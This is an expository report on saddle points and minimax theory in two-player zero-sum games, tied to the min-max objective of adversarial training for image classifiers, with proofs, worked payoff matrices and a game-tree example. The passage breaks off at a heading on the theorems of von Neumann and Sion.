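# Saddle points in zero-sum games and why adversarial training can lack them

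## The two players and the adversarial training objective

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A saddle point is a pair of strategies, one for each player, from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The theory dates to John von Neumann's work in 1928, and mathematicians have since worked out in some detail when saddle points exist and what follows when they do. Adversarial training, a much newer method, fits a machine-learning model to inputs that an attacker has altered to make the model fail. Its formula contains a minimum and a maximum, as the formulas of zero-sum games do, and researchers often describe it in the language of games. However, neural networks violate several assumptions of the classical theorems.

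### Payoffs, strategies and the order of play

In the simplest zero-sum games, each player has a finite list of actions. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe such a game as a matrix of numbers. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, neither knowing the other's pick, and the entry where the two meet is the amount that one pays the other. More generally, a game has a payoff function f(x, y), where the minimiser chooses x to make f small and the maximiser chooses y to make f large. This report uses that convention throughout, but Karlin and Peres let the row player maximise, so their inequalities run the other way.

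A pure strategy is a single choice. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices, and its payoff is the expected payoff. A best response is a strategy that is optimal against a given strategy of the opponent. In a finite game, at least one best response is always a pure strategy, because the payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

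Suppose now that one player has to commit first and the other sees the choice before answering. If the minimiser commits to x, the maximiser answers with the y that makes f(x, y) largest, so the minimiser should pick the x for which that largest number is smallest. The result is the min-max value, min_x max_y f(x, y). If the maximiser commits first, the same reasoning gives the max-min value, max_y min_x f(x, y). (Where a minimum or maximum is not attained, the greatest lower bound or least upper bound takes its place.)

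The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value. For any x and any y,

min_x′ f(x′, y) ≤ f(x, y) ≤ max_y′ f(x, y′).

The left end depends only on y and the right end only on x, so the inequality still holds after maximizing the left end over y and minimizing the right end over x. This completes the proof, which requires no assumptions about f, not even continuity or convexity. *Minimax theorems*, a set of University of Michigan lecture notes, explains the result in terms of play. Moving second is never a disadvantage, because the second player can adapt to the first player's move. The duality gap is the min-max value minus the max-min value.

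Matching pennies has a gap. Each player shows one side of a coin. The maximiser wins if the coins match and the minimiser wins if they differ, so the payoffs are these:

| | Maximiser: heads | Maximiser: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimiser: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Minimiser: tails** | −1 | +1 |

If the minimiser shows a coin first, the maximiser copies it, and the min-max value is +1. If the maximiser shows first, the minimiser shows the opposite side, and the max-min value is −1. The duality gap is 2, and no pair of pure strategies is stable, because in every pair one player would do better by turning their coin over.

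LaValle (2020), in *Regret*, interprets the duality gap as the players' total regret when each makes their safest pure choice, the one with the best worst case, and then sees what the other chose. The minimiser's regret is the payoff minus the max-min value, because the max-min value is the lowest payoff the minimiser could have obtained against the maximiser's safe choice. The maximiser's regret is the min-max value minus the payoff. When the two regrets are added, the payoff cancels and the duality gap remains. In matching pennies, the loser's regret equals the whole gap.

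Randomising closes the gap here. If the minimiser shows heads with probability p, the maximiser expects 2p − 1 from heads and 1 − 2p from tails, and the larger of these is |2p − 1|. The minimiser reduces this to 0 by choosing p = 1/2. The same calculation for the maximiser also gives 0, so the two values are equal and neither player loses anything by announcing its mixed strategy first. The announcement gives only the probability, since an opponent who saw the coin itself would win every time. Von Neumann's theorem extends this equality to every finite zero-sum game.

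### Adversarial examples and measures of robustness

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy define adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations that lead a model to a confident wrong answer. Worst-case perturbations can cause more errors than random ones. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared adversarial and randomly distorted images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network correctly classified about half of the randomly distorted images, although the digits were hardly readable, and none of the adversarial images.

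Ordinary training offers little protection against adversarial attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a large network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered test images, but only 3.5% after a 20-step attack altered them.

Any such figure is meaningful only if the attacker is limited, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog does not expose a flaw in the classifier. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which caps the distance between the original and altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues mostly measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, so the permitted perturbations form a box around each image. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they set ε to 0.3.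 Commenting on an earlier paper, they note that a budget above 0.5 would be pointless because the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, they set ε to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Given a budget ε, the adversarial risk of a model is its expected loss when every input is replaced by the worst input within distance ε. The loss measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. For a deep network, nobody can compute adversarial risk exactly in general, because finding the worst input is a hard optimisation problem. Experimenters therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst permitted input, because the attack may miss errors that a stronger one would find. A high robust accuracy may therefore be due to a weak attack rather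 than a robust model.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model under test and computes the perturbation from its gradients. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against another model and reuses it. This works surprisingly often. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples also fooled networks trained from scratch with different settings or on entirely separate data. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks, though. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step white-box attack and 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy. They call transferred attacks "black-box", a broader term for any attack without direct access to the model.

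### The objective

Goodfellow and colleagues had already used adversarial examples as training data, and had lowered a network's error on the MNIST test set by doing so. Mądry and colleagues turned the practice into an explicit optimisation problem. Their notation uses x and y for the input and its label, which collides with the notation of games, so here z is an input, c its correct label and x the weights of the model. L(x, z, c) is the loss on that example. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the expected loss E[L(x, z, c)] over the data. The adversarial version is

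min_x E[ max_δ L(x, z + δ, c) ],

where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the alteration of this input that hurts this model most. The outer minimum is the defender's: find the weights for which the expected damage is least. The quantity inside the outer minimum is exactly the adversarial risk. In practice an average over training examples stands in for the expectation, since nobody has access to the full distribution of the data.

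*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats the formula as a game in which the attacker's strategy y is a rule that assigns a perturbation to every example in the data. The payoff f(x, y) is the expected loss of the model x on the data perturbed by y. Because the rule can treat each example separately, the attacker's best rule applies the worst perturbation to each one, so the maximum can move outside the expectation. The objective becomes min_x max_y f(x, y), with the model as minimiser and the attacker as maximiser.

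### One training step

Training works through the data in small batches. For each image in a batch the algorithm first builds an attack on the current weights. It starts from a random point in the box around the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the direction of change in the image that raises the loss fastest. It keeps only the sign of each component and moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction:

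δ ← project( δ + α · sign(∇_z L(x, z + δ, c)) ).

The projection moves any pixel that has left the box back to the box's edge. The algorithm then repeats the move from the new point. This is projected gradient ascent on the loss, but researchers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because it is equivalent to descent on the negative loss. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

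The second half of the step updates the model. The algorithm holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss on them with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly down that gradient. It then discards the perturbations, so the next time an image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point, against weights that have since changed.

The defender wants to lower the worst-case loss φ(x) = max_y f(x, y), but the weight update ignores how the worst attack changes with the weights x. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as maxima. If f is smooth enough in x and the worst attack y at the current x is unique, then the gradient of φ at x equals the gradient of f(x, y) with y held fixed, so to first order the defender can ignore the change in the attack.

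A neural network may not satisfy either condition. Common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points, which Mądry and colleagues dismiss as too rare to encounter in practice. The worst attack may also not be unique. They state as a corollary that the gradient at any worst attack, if it is not zero, gives a direction that lowers φ, but this can fail when attacks tie. Take f(x, y) = xy with y equal to −1 or 1, so that φ(x) = |x|. At x = 0 both attacks are equally bad. Following the gradient at y = 1, the defender would reduce x, but any reduction raises |x|.

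Gradient ascent may also stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the perturbation raises the loss but a very different perturbation would. Mądry and colleagues tested this experimentally by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concede that isolated perturbations with much higher losses could still exist, but the experiment suggests that attacks of this type rarely find them.

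Balcan and colleagues idealise the training loop as alternating best responses, in which the attacker finds the worst perturbations for the latest model and the defender then finds the best model for those perturbations. In practice, the updates are less balanced, because the attack starts from scratch on each image and takes several steps, while the weights take one small step per batch.

### What a solution of the objective is

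In the adversarial training objective, the defender commits to a model and the attacker responds to it. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that this makes adversarial training a sequential game, whereas the usual notion of equilibrium applies to games in which both sides move at once. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) makes the same distinction, calling the solution of the sequential game a Stackelberg equilibrium and that of the simultaneous game a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is the same as a saddle point.

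The two definitions differ in one place. A pair (x∗, y∗) is a saddle point if, for all x and y,

f(x∗, y) ≤ f(x∗, y∗) ≤ f(x, y∗).

It is a min-max point, a solution of the sequential game, if

f(x∗, y) ≤ f(x∗, y∗) ≤ max_y′ f(x, y′).

Saddle points and min-max points both satisfy the left-hand inequality, which means that y∗ is a worst attack on x∗. They differ in the right-hand inequality. A saddle point requires that no other model x do better against y∗ than x∗ does, whereas a min-max point requires only that no other model x do better against the worst attack on x than x∗ does against y∗. The worst attack on x is at least as damaging to x as y∗ is, so every saddle point is a min-max point, but a min-max point may not be a saddle point.

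Jin and colleagues note that a min-max point exists whenever f is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. A saddle point may not exist even under these conditions, and their example is the smooth function f(x, y) = sin(x + y), with x and y each ranging from 0 to 2π. Whatever x the minimiser picks, the maximiser can bring the sine up to 1, so every x is equally good and each belongs to a min-max point. But against any fixed y the minimiser can bring the sine down to −1, so no pair (x, y) is a saddle point, just as in matching pennies.

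Mądry and colleagues call their objective a "saddle point problem", and many later papers use the same term, but the formula defines a min-max point. A model that attains a low value of the objective resists every attack within the budget, whether or not the game between model and attack also has a saddle point.

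## Why saddle points share one payoff and can be interchanged

In a zero-sum game, all saddle points have the same payoff, and if the two players take their strategies from different saddle points, the resulting pair is again a saddle point. Both facts follow from the inequalities that define a saddle point (x∗, y∗): for every x and every y,

f(x∗, y) ≤ f(x∗, y∗) ≤ f(x, y∗).

At a saddle point, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. If the minimiser chooses the row of a payoff matrix and the maximiser chooses the column, a saddle point is an entry that is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column, possibly tied with others.

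"Saddle point" has a different meaning in calculus, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Saddle point in game theory* points out. In calculus, it is a point where the first derivatives vanish and the function curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, regardless of which player controls which direction. The function y² − x² has a calculus saddle at the origin, but both players would want to leave it, because the minimizing player can lower the payoff by changing x and the maximizing player can raise it by changing y. The function x − y, with both variables between 0 and 1, has its game-theoretic saddle point at (0, 0), where neither derivative is zero. The players stay there only because neither variable can go below 0. The game-theoretic definition also covers deviations of any size, whereas a local saddle point has to withstand only small ones.

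### Saddle points are pairs of optimal strategies

A strategy x is optimal if its worst case, max_y f(x, y), equals the min-max value, and a strategy y is optimal if its worst case, min_x f(x, y), equals the max-min value. In *Zero Sum Games*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) suggest that a player might choose such a strategy either because they always assume the worst or because they expect the opponent to anticipate the move and respond well. In both cases, the player can find an optimal strategy without checking whether the game has an equilibrium.

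Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, proves that a saddle point exists exactly when the min-max and max-min values are equal and both players have an optimal strategy. The saddle points are then all the pairs (x, y) in which both x and y are optimal. Calder lets x maximise, so the argument below swaps the players' roles.

Suppose first that (x∗, y∗) is a saddle point. Then

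min-max value ≤ max_y f(x∗, y) = f(x∗, y∗) = min_x f(x, y∗) ≤ max-min value.

The two equalities restate the definition of a saddle point. The outer inequalities hold because the min-max value is the lowest worst-case payoff over all x, and the max-min value is the highest worst-case payoff over all y. But the max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, so all the quantities in the line are equal, and x∗ and y∗ are both optimal.

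For the converse, suppose that both values equal v, that x∗ is any optimal strategy of the minimiser and that y∗ is any optimal strategy of the maximiser. Then

v = min_x f(x, y∗) ≤ f(x∗, y∗) ≤ max_y f(x∗, y) = v,

so f(x∗, y∗) = v. No y can push the payoff against x∗ above v, and no x can push it below v against y∗, which makes the pair a saddle point.

Both conditions are necessary. In Calder's example, again with the players swapped, the payoff is f(x, y) = xy, where the minimiser chooses any x from −1 to 1 and the maximiser chooses y to be −1 or 1. This is matching pennies when only the minimiser may randomise. Both players have optimal strategies, but the min-max value is 0 and the max-min value is −1, so there is no saddle point. The two values can also be equal without a saddle point. If the minimiser names any positive number x and pays that amount, both values are 0, but the minimiser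 has no optimal strategy because a smaller x is always available. Existence theorems give conditions that rule out both failures.

### Two saddle points in one game

The equality of payoffs and the interchange of strategies already follow from this characterisation, but they also have a direct proof that never mentions optimal strategies. Mansour, Krasovsky and Messinger (2010), in *2-Player Zero Sum Games*, give it, as does *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023). Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be saddle points. They are opposite corners of a rectangle whose other corners are (x₂, y₁) and (x₁, y₂), and going round the rectangle gives

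f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₂) ≤ f(x₁, y₂) ≤ f(x₁, y₁).

The first step holds because x₁ is a best response to y₁, so switching to x₂ cannot lower the payoff. The second holds because y₂ is a best response to x₂. The third and fourth follow from the same argument with the two saddle points exchanged. The chain starts and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal.

We still need to check that (x₁, y₂) is a saddle point. For any y, f(x₁, y) ≤ f(x₁, y₁) = f(x₁, y₂), so the maximiser cannot gain by leaving y₂. For any x, f(x, y₂) ≥ f(x₂, y₂) = f(x₁, y₂), so the minimiser cannot gain by leaving x₁. The same argument works for (x₂, y₁). The proof requires no assumptions about f or the strategy sets, and Mansour and colleagues note that it covers both pure and mixed strategies. Balcan and colleagues use this kind of chain of inequalities to prove that a robust linear classifier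 is unique.

The following matrix has four saddle points. The minimiser picks the row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Row 2** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Row 3** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Column minimum** | 2 | 0 | 2 | |

The smallest row maximum is 2, in rows 1 and 3. The largest column minimum is also 2, in columns 1 and 3. The value of the game is therefore 2, and the saddle points are the four corners. The centre entry is also 2 but is not a saddle point, since the maximiser could raise the payoff to 5 by moving to column 1, and the minimiser could lower it to 0 by moving to row 3. Runestone Academy's *Equilibrium Points* warns that an outcome with the equilibrium payoff need not be an equilibrium.

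If the players may randomise, the minimiser's optimal strategies are all the mixtures of rows 1 and 3, because any weight on row 2 would let the maximiser get more than 2 by playing column 1. Likewise, the maximiser's optimal strategies are all the mixtures of columns 1 and 3. On a plot of the weight on row 1 against the weight on column 1, the saddle points fill a square with the four pure ones at its corners.

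Interchangeable strategies can perform differently against an opponent who makes mistakes. Rows 1 and 3 both give the minimiser a loss of 2 if the maximiser plays well. If the maximiser mistakenly plays column 2, the loss is 1 in row 1 and 0 in row 3. Similarly, two models with the same adversarial risk can have different losses under an attack that is weaker than the worst one.

A best response to an optimal strategy need not be optimal. Suppose f(x, y) = xy and both players choose from −1 to 1. This is matching pennies with randomised strategies, where 0 stands for an even chance of heads and tails. The only optimal strategies are x = 0 and y = 0, so (0, 0) is the only saddle point. But every y gives a payoff of 0 against x = 0, so every y is a best response to it. If the maximiser plays y = 1, the minimiser can lower the payoff to −1 by playing x = −1. Similarly, an attack can do the most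 damage possible to an optimal model but little damage to another model. An algorithm that looks for best responses can therefore reach an optimal strategy for one player while the other player's strategy is still poor.

### Games that are not zero-sum

The chain of inequalities works because both players' best responses are defined by the same function f. In other games, each player has a separate payoff function, so inequalities about one function cannot be joined to inequalities about the other. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives an example, in which both players now want high payoffs. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

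| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both (a, α) and (b, β) are equilibria, but the row player prefers (b, β) and the column player prefers (a, α). If each player chooses their strategy from the equilibrium they prefer, the result is (b, α), which is not an equilibrium and is worse for both. The textbook chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* calls this a coordination problem and points out that zero-sum games with an equilibrium do not have it. In those games, each player can pick any optimal strategy without knowing the opponent's choice, and the two strategies will always form a saddle point.

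Nash made this property a condition for a game to have a solution. He calls a game solvable if replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from another equilibrium always gives an equilibrium. The solution is then the set of all equilibria. Every finite two-person zero-sum game is solvable in mixed strategies, but the coordination game above is not. Nash also defines strong solvability, which further requires that any deviation from an equilibrium that leaves the deviating player's payoff unchanged leads to another equilibrium. Matching pennies fails this stronger test because, when one player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, the opponent can switch to any strategy without changing their own payoff, but nearly all of these switches destroy the equilibrium.

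Equilibria in a zero-sum game have equal payoffs and are interchangeable, but in general neither property implies the other. In one of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The two pure equilibria have equal payoffs but are not interchangeable. In another, each player's payoff depends only on what the *other* player does. Nobody can gain by deviating, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. These equilibria are all interchangeable, but a player's payoff may be anything from 0 to 1. Subtracting the part of each payoff that the opponent controls leaves a zero-sum game with the same equilibria, in which both players always get 0. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) describes a class of games that can be turned into zero-sum games without changing their equilibria. In that class,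 equilibria are always interchangeable but may differ in payoff.

The result also depends on having only two players. Suppose the coordination game gains a third player, who has only one strategy and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The payoffs now sum to zero in every cell, but the equilibria are the same as before and still do not interchange. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues find the same failures in a family of multiplayer zero-sum games that keep some convenient features of the two-player case, such as equilibria that can be computed efficiently.

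With two players, however, the payoffs don't have to sum to zero. It is enough for the game to be strictly competitive, which means that whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the opponent has the reverse preference. Every inequality between one player's payoffs then gives the reversed inequality for the other's, so both properties follow from the same chain of inequalities as before.

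If the condition covers mixed strategies, this hardly extends beyond zero-sum games. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, prove that in a finite game one player's payoff u₂ must then equal −λu₁ + μ, where u₁ is the other player's payoff, λ is a positive number and μ is any constant. Changing the scale or adding a constant does not change any best response, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Adler and colleagues say that textbooks had long asserted this payoff relation without proof. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the result to all games with convex strategy sets and payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy.

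If the condition covers only pure strategies, the class is larger. *Strictly Competitive Games* gives an example in which the row player chooses T or B, the column player chooses L, M or R, and both want high payoffs. Here are the six outcomes in order of the row player's payoff:

| Choices | B and R | B and M | T and L | T and M | T and R | B and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player's payoff** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
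| **Column player's payoff** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The column player's payoff falls at every step, so the two players rank these outcomes in exactly opposite orders. If the row player chooses B and the column player randomises evenly between L and R, the expected payoffs are 3.5 for the row player and 3 for the column player. If the row player chooses T and the column player randomises evenly between L and M, both expect 3.5. The row player is indifferent between these two cases but the column player prefers the second, so their interests are no longer exactly opposed once they can randomise.

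### Bracketing the value

An algorithm rarely lands exactly on a saddle point, but any pair of strategies gives some information about the value of the game. For every x and y,

min_x′ f(x′, y) ≤ max-min value ≤ min-max value ≤ max_y′ f(x, y′).

If the game has a value, it lies between the worst case of the maximiser's strategy y and the worst case of the minimiser's strategy x. In matching pennies, suppose that the minimiser shows heads with probability 0.6 and the maximiser with probability 0.7. The maximiser's highest possible expected payoff against the minimiser's strategy is 0.2, and the lowest the minimiser could hold it to against the maximiser's strategy is −0.4, so the value is between −0.4 and 0.2 (it is 0). Each bound depends on only one player's strategy, so the two strategies can come from different algorithms.

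The payoff f(x, y) also lies inside the bracket. Its distance from the upper end is what the maximiser could gain by deviating, and its distance from the lower end is what the minimiser could gain. In the example, the payoff is 0.08, and the maximiser could gain 0.12 and the minimiser 0.48, which add up to the bracket's width of 0.6. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use this width to measure how far a pair is from equilibrium. They call it the duality gap of the pair, which is different from the duality gap of the game. The bracket is never narrower than the game's duality gap, so if that gap is G, at least one player can gain G/2 or more by deviating from any pair of strategies.

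The same idea works when the payoffs are uncertain. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) considers games where only lower and upper bounds on the payoffs are available. A maximiser's strategy guarantees at least as much in the real game as it does under the lower bounds, and a minimiser's strategy concedes no more in the real game than it does under the upper bounds. The true value therefore lies between these two guarantees.

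### Approximate saddle points

Suppose neither player can gain more than e by deviating from a certain pair. (The usual symbol, ε, already denotes the perturbation budget.) The bracket around that pair is then at most 2e wide, and if the game has a value, the pair's payoff is within e of it. Conversely, as Yang and colleagues note, if the bracket is at most e wide, neither player can gain more than e by deviating.

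Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be two pairs of this kind. The chain of inequalities still works, but every step may now lose e:

f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₁) + e ≤ f(x₂, y₂) + 2e.

Exchanging the two pairs gives the same bound in the other direction, so their payoffs differ by at most 2e.

Swapping the strategies gives the pair (x₁, y₂). The maximiser can get at most f(x₁, y₁) + e against x₁. The payoff at the swapped pair is at least f(x₂, y₂) − e, because x₂ is within e of a best response to y₂, and f(x₂, y₂) − e is at least f(x₁, y₁) − 3e. The maximiser therefore gains at most 4e by deviating. The same argument with the players' roles reversed shows that the minimiser also gains at most 4e.

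These bounds cannot be improved, as a small matrix shows. The minimiser again picks the row.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| **x₂** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The payoff is 1 at (x₁, y₁) and −1 at (x₂, y₂), and at each pair either player could gain 1 by deviating. So e is 1, and the payoffs differ by the full 2e. At the swapped pair (x₁, y₂), the payoff is −2, and the maximiser could gain 4 by moving to y₃. The other swap, (x₂, y₁), is an exact saddle point.

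Strategies can be far from optimal ones even when neither player gains much by deviating. For finite games with mixed strategies, Yang and colleagues cite a result that the distance to the nearest equilibrium is at most the width of the bracket divided by a positive constant, but this constant depends on the game and may be tiny. In matching pennies for a stake of 0.001 instead of 1, the bracket is never wider than 0.002, even if both players always show heads.

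For adversarial training, the upper end of the bracket is the model's adversarial risk, and the lower end is the lowest loss any model could reach on the attack's perturbed data. With deep networks, the estimate of the upper end is too low if the attack used to measure it is weak, and the estimate of the lower end is too high if training misses the best model for the perturbed data. Both errors make the bracket look narrower than it is, so a model and an attack can look close to equilibrium only because the searches for better responses were weak.

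## When a pure saddle point exists

Some zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, have no saddle point in pure strategies. In a finite game, one can check for a saddle point by inspecting the payoff matrix. An infinite game has no such matrix, so mathematicians rely on theorems that guarantee a saddle point under certain conditions. A game that violates these conditions may still have one.

### Testing a finite game

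A matrix game in which the minimiser picks the row has a pure saddle point exactly when the smallest row maximum (the min-max value) equals the largest column minimum (the max-min value). The saddle point is where the row and column that give these values cross.

Raghavan, in *Zero-sum two-person games*, analyses a guessing game in which the maximiser picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. The minimiser guesses until correct, hears after each wrong guess whether it was too high or too low, and pays one unit per guess. Leaving out obviously bad plans, the minimiser has five:

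| Order of guesses | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 2, 3** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **1, 3, 2** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **2, then the only card left** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **3, 1, 2** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **3, 2, 1** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Column minimum** | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The min-max value is 2 and the max-min value is 1, so there is no pure saddle point. With mixed strategies, the value is 9/5. The maximiser picks cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The minimiser starts with card 2 with probability 3/5 and uses the orders 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 with probability 1/5 each.

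A 2 by 2 matrix lacks a saddle point exactly when both entries on one diagonal are strictly larger than both entries on the other. If there is no saddle point, then in every cell at least one player gains by moving. A player who has just made a profitable move would lose by reversing it, so the next profitable move must be the opponent's. Their moves therefore cycle through all four cells, with the maximiser raising the payoff and the minimiser lowering it. The cells the maximiser moves to lie on one diagonal, and each has a larger payoff than both cells on the other.

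Shapley (1963), in *Some topics in two-person games*, proved that a matrix of any size has a saddle point if every 2 by 2 submatrix has one. (A submatrix is what remains after deleting some rows and columns.) The proof uses the value v that the game has in mixed strategies. Take the row with the fewest entries above v, and suppose it has k of them, where k is at least 1. Choose one, in column j. Some other row must have an entry of at most v in column j, or the maximiser could play that column and always get more than v. This second row has at least k entries above v, all outside column j, while the first row has only k − 1 outside column j. So there is a column j′ where the second row is above v and the first is not:

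| | Column j | Column j′ |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | above v | at most v |
| **Second row** | at most v | above v |

This submatrix has no saddle point, which contradicts the hypothesis. Therefore k is 0, and some row has no entry above v. The same argument with the players exchanged gives a column with no entry below v. The row and column cross at an entry equal to v, which is a saddle point.

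The converse is false. If the minimiser in matching pennies gets a third option that wins 2 units whatever the maximiser shows, the game has a saddle point, but the original 2 by 2 game is still a submatrix without one.

Shapley's hypothesis is much stronger than the existence of a saddle point. Shapley shows that when it holds, one player always has a strategy whose best outcome is no better than the worst outcome of another of their strategies. Deleting that strategy leaves a smaller matrix that satisfies the same hypothesis, so the players can continue until only one outcome remains. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2008), in *Criteria or solvability of bimatrix games based on excluding certain 2×2 subgames*, add that under this hypothesis a series of strict improvements, made by one player at a time, can never return to its starting point.

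Larger submatrices can also be used to test for a saddle point, provided that no row or column contains the same number twice. Shapley's counterexample shows that the test can fail when there are ties. After exchanging the players, its rows are (1, −2, 2), (0, 0, −1) and (−1, 2, 3). Any two of these rows form a matrix with a saddle point, but the full matrix has none, because its min-max value is 0 and its max-min value is −1. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) describes a later result that every matrix larger than 2 by 2 without a saddle point has a row or column that can be removed without creating one. In Shapley's example, the first column is one that can be removed.

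### Random matrices

Suppose the entries of an m by n matrix are independent draws from one continuous distribution. All saddle points of a matrix have the same payoff, and ties between entries have probability zero, so the matrix has at most one saddle point with probability one.

A given entry shares its row with n − 1 others and its column with m − 1 others. It is a saddle point if it is larger than all the others in its row and smaller than all the others in its column. These m + n − 1 entries, including the given one, are equally likely to be in any of (m + n − 1)! orders. In a favourable order, the m − 1 column entries occupy the top places in any order, the given entry comes next, and the n − 1 row entries follow in any order. There are (m − 1)!(n − 1)! such orders. Since at most one of the mn entries can be a saddle point, their probabilities add up:

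P(m, n) = mn · (m − 1)!(n − 1)! / (m + n − 1)! = m!n! / (m + n − 1)!.

The probability is 2/3 for a 2 by 2 matrix, 1/5 for a 4 by 3 matrix and about 0.0001 for a 10 by 10 matrix. In *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints*, Cook (2020) derives bounds for n by n matrices proportional to n^(3/2)/4^n, so for large n, adding one row and one column cuts the probability to roughly a quarter of its previous value. The probability falls much more slowly if one player has only two strategies. For a 2 by n matrix, the formula gives 2/(n + 1), or about 2% when n is 100.

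In most real games, however, the payoffs are not independent draws, and the rules can guarantee a saddle point no matter how large the matrix is.

### Games of perfect information

In a game of perfect information, the players move one at a time and each sees every earlier move. Every finite zero-sum game of this kind has a saddle point in pure strategies. A pure strategy here specifies a move for every position where the player might have to choose.

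Backward induction finds the saddle point by starting from the end of the game. In the tree below, the minimiser chooses left or right, then the maximiser sees that choice and picks up or down. The numbers are the payoffs.

```
            ┌ up ──── 3
  ┌ left ───┤
  │         └ down ── 5
──┤
  │         ┌ up ──── 4
  └ right ──┤
            └ down ── 1
```

The maximiser would choose down after left and get 5, or up after right and get 4. The minimiser therefore goes right, and the value is 4. Written as a matrix, the same game has four columns, one for each of the maximiser's plans. In each column's label, the first word is the reply to left and the second is the reply to right.

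| | Up, up | Up, down | Down, up | Down, down | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Right** | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Column minimum** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | |

At the saddle point, the minimiser goes right and the maximiser's plan is "down, up". The plan "up, up" also yields 4 against right, but the minimiser could then go left and reduce the payoff to 3. A plan in a saddle point may need good answers even to moves that the opponent does not make.

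The general proof follows the same steps. Each final position has its payoff as its value. Each earlier position takes the lowest value among its successors if the minimiser moves there, or the highest if the maximiser does. If the minimiser always moves to a successor with the lowest value, those moves leave the value unchanged and the maximiser's moves cannot raise it, so the final payoff is at most the value of the starting position. Similarly, a maximiser who always moves to a successor with the highest value gets at least the starting value, so the two plans form a saddle point. The theorem covers chess and Go under rules that prevent endless play, but their trees are far too large to work through in full.

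The result depends on the maximiser seeing the minimiser's move. If the maximiser must choose up or down without knowing that move, only two plans remain, "up, up" and "down, down". The min-max value is still 4, but the max-min value falls to 3, so there is no longer a saddle point.

Any min-max point becomes a saddle point of a larger game if the maximiser chooses a rule that assigns a response to every x, instead of a single response. The saddle point consists of an x with the lowest worst case and the rule of always giving the response that is worst for the minimiser. In adversarial training, the attacker would choose a method for attacking every possible model instead of a particular set of perturbations.

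### The theorems of von Neumann and Sion

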